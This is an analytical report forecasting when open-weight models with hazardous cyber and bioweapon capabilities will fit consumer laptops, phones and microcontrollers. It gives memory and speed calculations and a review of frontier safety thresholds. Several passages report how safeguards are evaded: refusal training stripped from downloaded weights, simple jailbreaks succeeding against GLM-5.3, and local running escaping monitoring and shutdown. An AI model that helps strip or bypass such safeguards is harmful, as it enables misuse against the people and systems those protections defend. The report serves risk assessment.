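# Forecasting when AI models with hazardous capabilities will run on consumer and embedded hardware

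## The forecast and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including code, one short piece at a time, by calculating with a very large set of stored numbers. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, mostly run in data centers, and people use them over the internet. Some can now help with work that could do serious damage, such as building cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. This report forecasts when models with these hazardous capabilities will run on hardware that anyone can own: gaming graphics cards, laptops, phones, and perhaps microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances and toys. The date matters because much of the current protection against misuse operates in the data center and is missing when someone runs a copy of the model elsewhere.

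### A guarded model and its downloadable match

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described as strikingly capable at computer security. It could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Anthropic kept the model off general release and gave it to chosen defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, the model's ability to build exploits was a primary reason for this caution. They were most worried by its ability to combine partial footholds into a complete attack.

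By the end of September, anyone could download a model with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August and then published it. Anthropic's researchers tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it too was strong at building complete exploits on its own. The blogger Vonk (2026) relays the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce that gap. On a second test of 100 tasks, which each required full control over an open-source program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%.

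GLM-5.3 matches the April frontier well at building single exploits, but the match is less certain for long operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. The result is consistent with Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which looked ahead to a downloadable model at Mythos's level and cautioned that open models have kept pace better on well-known benchmarks than at working reliably in varied situations. Closed models had improved by September, but this kind of forecast tracks a fixed level of ability, and a stronger model elsewhere does not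 stop attacks at that level from working.

mlx-community prepared *GLM-5.3-4bit*, a compressed copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to run on a home computer. Its makers say it "fits comfortably" on a single Apple Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, which is far more than a gaming card or a phone has. They also call the copy stable and fast, but that doesn't show how much of the exploit-building skill survives the compression.

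### Parameters, tokens, training and compression

The numbers stored in a model are its *parameters*. Most are *weights*, multipliers that set how strongly one intermediate result counts toward the next, but people in the field also use "the weights" to mean all the parameters or the file that holds them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page.

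Text enters and leaves a model as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, the model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation, so people measure a model's speed on a device in tokens per second.

*Training* sets the parameters. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Post-training then adjusts the resulting base model using examples of good answers and tasks that a person or a program can grade. The difference matters to a forecast because post-training can add a skill without adding parameters. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the 100 control tasks. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026),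 the two models have the same base and "every gain comes from post-training". A computer with room for GLM-5.2 therefore has room for GLM-5.3 and its new skill.

*Inference* is the use of a trained model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed, and producing an answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so a person can run a model at home that only a data center could have trained. Whether a device can run the model depends on whether it can hold the parameters and read them quickly.

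An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, though its developer may keep the training data and code secret. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum that runs from systems a company keeps to itself, through hosted access, to full publication of weights, data and code. Zhang puts the critical boundary for misuse at the point where the weights become public.

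*Quantization* shrinks the model file by rounding each parameter to a coarser value that needs fewer bits. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and quantization reduces that to eight, four or fewer. A four-bit copy takes about a quarter of the memory. Rounding also makes the model less accurate. inferencerlabs' *GLM-5.3-Flash-MLX-Q9* provides a copy of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, at about nine bits and describes that width as nearly lossless. The same page lists a token accuracy of only 43% at about 3.5 bits.

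*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers train the student on the teacher's answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the size, though it may do better on familiar kinds of problems than on new ones. Interconnects says distillation contributes to the good benchmark scores of open models, but not necessarily by a large amount.

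A *mixture-of-experts model* contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing calculation sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, has 744 billion parameters and uses a fraction of them for each token. This design reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them must remain accessible.

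### What local running removes

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through computers the company controls. Zhang notes that the company can update its safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down. If the model instead runs locally, meaning on a device the user holds and with no outside server, the company can't monitor or block requests.

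Account requirements can't control who uses a downloaded model, because anyone who has the file can run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article from August 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, while Z.ai chose temporary guardrails.

A host also has no logs to check when a model runs on a user's own hardware. With logs, it can use classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests, to search its records. It can also notice when one customer's harmless-looking questions add up to an attack, and ban that customer. These measures "require control over access to the model", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

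Refusals can come from filters on the host's computers, which block a request or an answer, or from training, which teaches the model itself to decline. Z.ai used both for GLM-5.3, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen, who list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the downloaded weights, and AISI points out that a user with the weights can often reverse it easily. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's "brakes" at about $1,200.

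Many attackers would not need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this result needs corroboration, and some exists for slightly older models. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly impeded their work with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again. A security consultant also said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could prompt their way past GLM-5.2's refusals.

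The remaining loss is the ability to withdraw or repair the model. Anthropic or an American regulator can switch Mythos off. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that this happened in June 2026 and compares Mythos with GLM-5.2, which nobody can switch off. A host that learns of a new way around its filters can also update them for all users at once, but it can't update a copy on a private disk.

Most of this control ends when the developer publishes the weights, even if no home machine can run the model yet. Any firm with enough servers can host an open-weight model, and AISI ran its tests through third-party hosts. But the owner of a rented server bills the user, may keep records and can close the account. Running the model locally removes that last outside party. Many law-abiding users want this because their data stays private and no provider can change the model, raise its price or retire it.

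### The four premises

The prediction that a hazardous capability will reach a given kind of device rests on four premises.

1. A frontier model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which assessors judge that a model makes serious misuse materially easier.
2. A developer releases weights of equal ability.
3. Later models reach that ability at a smaller size.
4. Devices gain memory and speed.

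Let S(t) be the memory that the smallest downloadable model above the threshold needs at date t, and M(t) the memory that a device of the chosen kind can give it. The forecast date is the first t at which S(t) ≤ M(t) and the device produces tokens fast enough to be useful. Until someone releases, steals or leaks the weights of a model above the threshold, S(t) has no finite value and no device has enough memory. After that, smaller models above the threshold reduce S and better devices increase M. Halving S has the same effect on the inequality as doubling M.

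Each kind of device has its own date. For a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, the inequality held almost as soon as GLM-5.3 was released, if we count the model's exploit-building as a crossing and assume that the skill survives compression. For the inequality to hold on a phone, S has to fall or M has to rise by a large amount.

Forecasters can measure how fast models are shrinking and devices are becoming more powerful. Manufacturers publish the memory and speed of their products, and *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI, includes work on how soon models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier models. Both trends also depend on people's choices, since phone makers decide how much memory to fit and developers decide whether to train small models at all. But many firms make these choices under steady commercial pressure, so it is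 reasonable to expect some continuity. Whether a model has crossed a hazard threshold is partly measurable, because testers can score the model, but officials and companies decide which score counts as hazardous.

The release of weights depends mostly on developers' decisions. Researchers can measure the lag between closed and open models, but that lag reflects what a handful of companies chose to do. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its own measurement whether open models would repeat the latest jumps at the frontier. Many developers have written if-then policies that require set safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and for a high enough threshold the safeguard may be no public release. Zhang cites Mythos as an example and adds that nobody knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure.

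Developers of open models have also begun to act on the risk, in milder ways. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on such grounds before. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It might have done better with the data left in, but hacking skill may be hard to leave out of a strong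 programming model.

One developer's decision to withhold a model also does little to limit access if another developer releases a comparable one. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers could each build a model above the threshold and that each has a 30% chance of releasing it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real decisions are linked, since one government could bind every lab in its country, so the outcome is less predictable than this calculation suggests. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) considered the matter settled by June. He took a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that they no longer believed anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users. Calling the debate moot goes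 too far, because a delay is still useful. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found before a comparable open model arrived.

The four premises also depend on one another, so a forecaster should not estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Better training methods improve frontier models and shrink the model needed for a given task, and a strong teacher model makes distillation easier. Where premises tend to come true together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that all of them hold. A policy change could have the opposite effect. If governments stopped the release of models above a threshold, companies might keep making those models smaller, but home users would be unable to download them.

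## What size of model a device can run

We can check whether S(t) ≤ M(t) if we know how many parameters a model has, how many bits each one takes and how much memory the device can spare. We can also calculate the model's maximum speed on the device from how fast the device reads its memory.

### The memory condition

A model fits on a device if

P × b + W ≤ M

where P is the number of parameters, b is the bytes per parameter, W is the working memory for the text in progress, and M is the device's memory budget, the part of its memory that a model can use. The budget is smaller than the advertised memory because the operating system and other programs need room as well. On a phone it can be much smaller, according to *Lever* (2026), a paper on running language models on smartphones.

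A byte is eight bits, so a billion parameters take 2 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, 1 GB at eight bits and half a gigabyte at four. The weights alone then need:

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 700 GB | 350 GB |

The model size in the last row is close to that of GLM-5. At four bits per weight, such a model takes up about eleven times the memory of a 32 GB gaming card.

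Real files are somewhat larger because quantization software usually rounds parameters in small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block. One common four-bit format uses blocks of 32 and averages 4.5 bits per parameter (Ngo, *te-comp*, 2026), so a 32-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB. Files labelled as four-bit can average even more. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a copy of Qwen3.6-27B labelled "Q4" averaged 5.24 bits per parameter.

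Most of the working memory goes to the key-value cache. For every token in the context, the text the model is currently working with, each layer of the model saves two lists of numbers so that it need not calculate them again. The cache takes

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where heads are the parallel units in a layer that save such lists. Vegasena (2026), in *Open-TQ-Metal*, works this out for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 such heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, every token adds about a third of a megabyte, and the model's full context of 128,000 tokens needs 40 GB. The weights themselves take 39.1 GB at four bits. By storing the cache at four bits too, Vegasena cut it to 12.5 GB and fitted everything into a Mac with 64 GB. Some newer models need far less cache, so for them the weights settle whether the model fits.

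### The speed bound

To produce one token, the processor reads every weight that takes part in the calculation and does very little arithmetic with each. It spends most of the time waiting for memory. This gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second memory can deliver to the processor. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip, which comes with up to 128 GB of memory, has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026).

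A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters at four bits therefore reads about 40 GB per token, and the ceiling on the M4 Max is 546 ÷ 40, or about 14 tokens per second. The test page oMLX's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* gives 11.1 tokens per second with a context of 1,000 tokens and 9.6 with 4,000. ("Abliterated" means that someone has edited the weights to remove the model's refusals, which has no bearing on speed.)

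OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, of which it uses only 5.1 billion per token. At four bits each, those active parameters take up about 2.6 GB, which puts the ceiling on the same laptop at about 214 tokens per second. oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* reports a measured speed of 75.3 tokens per second. That is almost seven times the speed of the smaller dense model, but much further below the ceiling. One reason is that the tested copy keeps some parameters at eight bits. If all the active parameters took eight bits, the ceiling would be 107 tokens per second.

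Other delays matter more when a model reads so little per token. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) compared two Apple chips, the M4 Pro and the M3 Ultra, which has three times the bandwidth. On a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the M3 Ultra generated 13.1 tokens per second and the M4 Pro 5.1. On an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the M3 Ultra was slightly slower, at 49.1 tokens per second compared with 52.3. Javat and Kazakov suspect that the bottleneck had become choosing experts and fetching them from scattered places in memory. The formula predicts the speed of dense models fairly well, but gives only an upper limit for mixture-of-experts models. It is also less reliable at very low bit widths, where a chip spends much of its time unpacking the compressed numbers. In *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025), a two-bit model could run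 faster than a one-bit model.

Long contexts slow a model down because the processor has to read the cache as well as the weights. oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* reports that generation speed on the newer M5 Max falls from 79.7 tokens per second at 1,000 tokens of context to 41.4 at 32,000 and 14.0 at 128,000. The user also has to wait while the model reads the prompt, which takes about four minutes for 128,000 tokens at the speed measured on the M5 Max. Arithmetic speed limits this stage more than memory bandwidth does, because the model can process many prompt tokens at once, as *BaseRT* (2026) explains.

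### Mixture-of-experts models and storage

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but all of them must stay accessible. For each token, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 10 of the 512 experts in each layer. According to *PagedMoE* (2026), those experts hold 7.55 billion of the 386.55 billion parameters in the model's expert pool. P in the memory condition therefore includes the whole pool, although only the active parameters count toward the speed bound.

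Software can leave the pool of experts on a solid-state drive (SSD) instead of in fast memory and load each expert when a token needs it. This removes the memory limit but makes the model much slower. In *Cacheable by Design*, Suram (2026) tried this with a 235-billion-parameter model on a desktop with an 8 GB graphics card and 32 GB of main memory. Each token needs about 12 GB of weights, and the drive delivers 2.4 GB per second. The model produced 0.13 tokens per second from a cold start and 0.44 after a warm-up. To reach ten tokens per second, the computer would have to supply weights 50 times as fast as its drive can.

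*DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748.5 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The model generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second. Long prompts are especially slow with this method because their tokens together use most of the model's experts. With a prompt of 3,764 tokens, the first word of the answer took 309 seconds to appear.

Keeping recently used experts in memory helps, since neighboring tokens often use the same ones. In Suram's recordings of a smaller model, a cache that held 13% of the experts served 66% of requests for experts. With a faster drive and more memory, generation can approach conversational speed. In *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes how Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at over 5.5 tokens per second on a 48 GB MacBook Pro.

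Software can gain more speed by sending a token to a similar expert already in memory, but then the model no longer computes exactly what it was trained to. Suram tested this on a small model. Cutting reads from storage by about 30% raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.8% in one trained copy and 2.0% in another. Cutting reads by 74% raised perplexity by 25%.

### What quantization costs

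Models lose almost no performance at eight bits; in *LogbQuant* (2026), eight-bit copies nearly matched the 16-bit originals. At four bits, the rounding method matters. In the same tests, simple linear rounding reduced the models to near-random guessing, while a logarithmic scale did better.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several quantization methods on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 72.5% on six reasoning and programming tests. Plain rounding to four bits lowered this to 61.2%, but four methods more careful than plain rounding stayed within two points of the original. With Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, even plain rounding to four bits did no harm. At three bits, the smaller model lost 5 to 27 points and the larger one 0.1 to 10, depending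 on the method. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the larger model clearly tolerated coarse rounding better. This matters here because models with hazardous skills have so far been large.

Heavily quantized models also reason at greater length, which accuracy scores don't measure. At three bits, Qwen3-30B generated 19% to 60% more reasoning on average, and with one quantization method it generated twice as much on a set of programming problems. The extra tokens can cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. On one test, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at four bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits.

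Developers who compress a model below three bits per parameter often store different parts at different precisions. A community copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier model with 284 billion parameters, stores its experts at about two bits and the more sensitive parts at eight. It takes 80.8 GB, so it fits on a 128 GB laptop. Hugging Face's article estimates that four-bit dense models lose one to three points on a broad index of ability, and that this two-bit mixture loses slightly more. The best laptop model scores 47 on that index.

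The startup PrismML's Bonsai 27B is a version of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to as little as about one bit per weight. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports the company's own average scores: 85.0 for the original, 80.5 for a copy that allows three values per weight, and 76.1 for the one-bit copy. Averages can hide a large loss in one area. The one-bit copy does worst at interpreting images and using tools, and AI agents depend on tools. *QuantiBias* measured behavior rather than skill, including how often a model's answers rebutted biased prompts. That share changed by no more than three points at four bits and above, but fell by 30.5 points in a one-bit model.

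These tests support four bits as a working assumption for a forecast, and three bits is plausible for large models compressed with careful methods. However, none of the tests covers building exploits, and a model that just clears a capability threshold at 16 bits could fall below it after compression.

### From gaming cards to single-board computers

A model *runs* on a device if the device can generate tokens with it at any speed. What counts as a *useful speed* depends on the user. Hugging Face's comparison required five tokens per second, about the pace of reading aloud, and Suram treated ten as usable. A patient user can accept a much lower speed for a short answer. At half a token per second, 500 tokens take about 17 minutes.

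Long tasks demand more of a device, which has to hold a growing context in memory and keep up its speed without overheating. In tests by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote about 15,400 tokens of reasoning for an average programming problem. Generating that many tokens takes under four minutes at 75 tokens per second and between 6 and 20 hours at the speeds Li measured.

| Device | Memory | Example | Tokens per second | What is practical |
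|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, M4 Max | 128 GB at 546 GB/s | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion parameters | 75 | Long tasks |
| Gaming card, RTX 5090 | 32 GB at 1,792 GB/s | GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion, about 6 bits | 151 | Long tasks |
| Laptop, Apple M3 | 16 GB at 100 GB/s | 8 billion, 4 bits | At most 22 (calculated) | Useful speed, some longer tasks |
| Phone, iPhone 17 Pro Max | Model takes 3.9 GB | Bonsai 27B, 1 bit | 11 | Useful speed in short sessions |
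| Single-board computer, RK3588 chip | 7.5 GB | Story model of 23 megabytes | Nearly 90 | Useful speed, trivial content |
| Microcontroller, NXP S32K344 | 512 kilobytes, plus 4 megabytes of flash | Story model, 8.3 million | 1 | Runs |

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter, with about 14 GB left for context. Models that don't fit on the card run much more slowly. Javat and Kazakov fit a dense 70-billion-parameter model on the card at about three bits per parameter, and it ran at 46.5 tokens per second. At four bits, a quarter of the model had to sit in the computer's main memory, and the speed dropped to 2.3 tokens per second. The connection between the card and main memory carries 32 to 64 GB per second, a small fraction of the card's own memory bandwidth.

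A 16 GB laptop can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at four bits, which takes about 4.5 GB, but a 32-billion-parameter model would need heavier compression to fit. The version of Bonsai 27B whose weights each take one of three values would fit. Notebookcheck's *AI without the cloud* puts its download size at 7.2 to 8.5 GB, more than the 5.9 GB advertised. At that size, a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB per second could generate at most 12 to 14 tokens per second.

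By the company's figures, the one-bit Bonsai generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The chip slows to cool itself after just over five minutes, and a full battery lasts about 67,000 tokens, or roughly four programming problems of the length above. Heat is a common problem. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone slowed steeply under repeated use, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra held a steadier pace after testers switched off its display and limited its context to 2,048 tokens.

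Phones can stream experts from storage too. Willison (2026) relayed a report of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. The speed bound gives almost the same figure if the 17 billion active parameters take four bits each and the phone's storage delivers 5 GB per second, which *Lever* treats as typical. By November, a model with 177 billion parameters could write 13.7 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro over the first 512 tokens (*Millie 2*, 2026). The average fell to 8.8 over 8,192 tokens, which took about a quarter of an hour to write. This is a useful speed for a model that would take more than 60 GB at three bits per parameter. The phone was slow to read long inputs. With a very long document already loaded, it processed new text at 60.6 tokens per second, so another 16,000 tokens took about four and a half minutes.

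Single-board computers are complete computers on one small circuit board, which hobbyists and manufacturers build into other equipment. In *Budgeting Bytes* (2026), a board with 7.5 GB of memory ran a 23 MB model that writes simple stories. The board has room for a model 200 times as large, but its processor was already the bottleneck. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a more practical use, in which a model with 28 million parameters on an Orange Pi board writes the first few words of a reply and a larger model in the cloud completes it.

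### Language models on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers have a few hundred kilobytes of fast working memory for the calculation in progress, and up to a few megabytes of slower flash for the program and the model's weights. Even so, developers have been putting language models on them for several years. *MCUBERT* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) processed texts of more than 512 tokens in under 256 kilobytes of memory. It used a small version of BERT, which analyzes text, for example to sort it into categories, but doesn't write replies. *Deeploy* (2024) put a small text-writing model on a research microcontroller named Siracusa. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

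In November 2026, Ngo demonstrated a language model running on an ordinary $25 automotive chip with a single processor core. The model has 8.3 million parameters and was also trained on TinyStories. To fit it into 4 megabytes of flash, Ngo quantized the weights to four bits and cut the vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 14,632. The complete program uses 3.62 megabytes of flash and 249 kilobytes of working memory, and generates about one token per second.

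The chip can carry on a simple exchange without connecting to another device. But its context holds only 96 tokens, a few sentences at most, so it can't follow a document or keep track of a task with many steps. The model was trained on simple stories, so it also has no technical knowledge, and its small vocabulary leaves out many words.

Microcontrollers do better at narrow jobs. *Oído* (2026) describes speech recognition on a $5 microcontroller that keeps up with a live speaker. The paper also shows that larger models are a problem because the chip reads its flash at 32 megabytes per second, over a hundred times slower than its fast working memory. *Budgeting Bytes* tested a specially designed model at a similar speed. With its weights streaming from a USB drive at 38 megabytes per second, the model generated 5.2 tokens of simple stories per second. An ordinary computer did the arithmetic,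 so the result shows only that storage would allow this pace.

The one-bit Bonsai is among the smallest general-purpose models with strong test scores, but at 3.9 GB it is about a thousand times too large for the flash on Ngo's chip. Adding a memory card would solve only the storage problem. At 32 megabytes per second, the chip would need two minutes to read the weights for a single token. The 27 billion multiplications for each token would take even longer, about half an hour at the rate Ngo measured.

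## Which capabilities count as hazardous and how a crossing is measured

A forecast of when phones or laptops will run hazardous models needs a definition of "hazardous" and a way to tell whether a model meets it. Most current definitions come from AI companies' if-then policies, known as safety frameworks. According to Zhang, nearly all of these frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

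### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI rates models as High or Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model is High in biology if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *BioTIER* that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in both areas.

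In biology, Anthropic separates help for people with basic training who pursue known weapons from help for experts who pursue new ones. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly give the first kind of help, so it applied protections equivalent to ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels. According to Marshall and colleagues, the model did not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for helping experts pursue new weapons. For cyberattacks, the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold, but the company still held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of its skill at building exploits. A forecaster who tracked only the formal thresholds of 2025 would not have counted that skill as a crossing.

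Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and uses a lower alert threshold as an early warning. In its 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level in either area if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro reached the CBRN alert threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the critical level, and Google took precautions with both models.

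The three companies' thresholds differ, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google's critical level without either company making a mistake. All of the models named here now have successors.

Few of these definitions contain a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard for the safeguards it triggers. Their review predates the 2026 revisions of the frameworks.

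They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A threshold can therefore change before a forecast resolves, so the forecaster has to settle its wording in advance.

Companies often act before they have proof that a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the company's warning that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods. The date a company applies stronger safeguards may therefore mark when it lost confidence that the model was safe, and the hazardous capability may arrive later.

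### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, generates 75 tokens per second on a high-end laptop. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so tests of the original version may understate how capable it could become. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to measure this potential before release by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then testing the result.

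For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles in which the solver has to reach a hidden text. They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with closed ones, including OpenAI's o3.

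The specially trained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score. Because these margins are so small, the reassuring conclusion depends heavily on whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below the High threshold.

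The study is evidence that a model small enough to run on an expensive laptop was still below OpenAI's High level in August 2025. It doesn't show what that model might do after further training, which can add skills, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. AsiaOne reports success rates of 12% and 14%, which agree with Vonk's counts of 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts.

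If the attempts were independent, the 1.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from GLM-5.3 being three points better to six points worse. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together. On the second test, where the models scored 4% and 6% on 100 tasks, the same calculation gives a range from four points better to eight points worse. The two models are clearly close on these tests, but the results don't establish that they are equal.

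Secondary reports identify the larger test as ExploitBench, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also uses. A model receives a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws. In its assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI also counts the tasks in which a model reaches each milestone toward a complete exploit.

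Partial credit for milestones probably explains why much higher ExploitBench scores are also in circulation. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Detecting vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
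| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack-development tasks completed | 130 | 247 |

The comparison is with June's Mythos 5, not the April preview. A forecaster would conclude from CyberGym that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, but from either of the other tests that it was well behind.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model. According to AsiaOne, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

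Z.ai also advertises the model's ability but draws a different conclusion about who should have access. At the launch, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should be able to use advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported. It published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities identified in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek.

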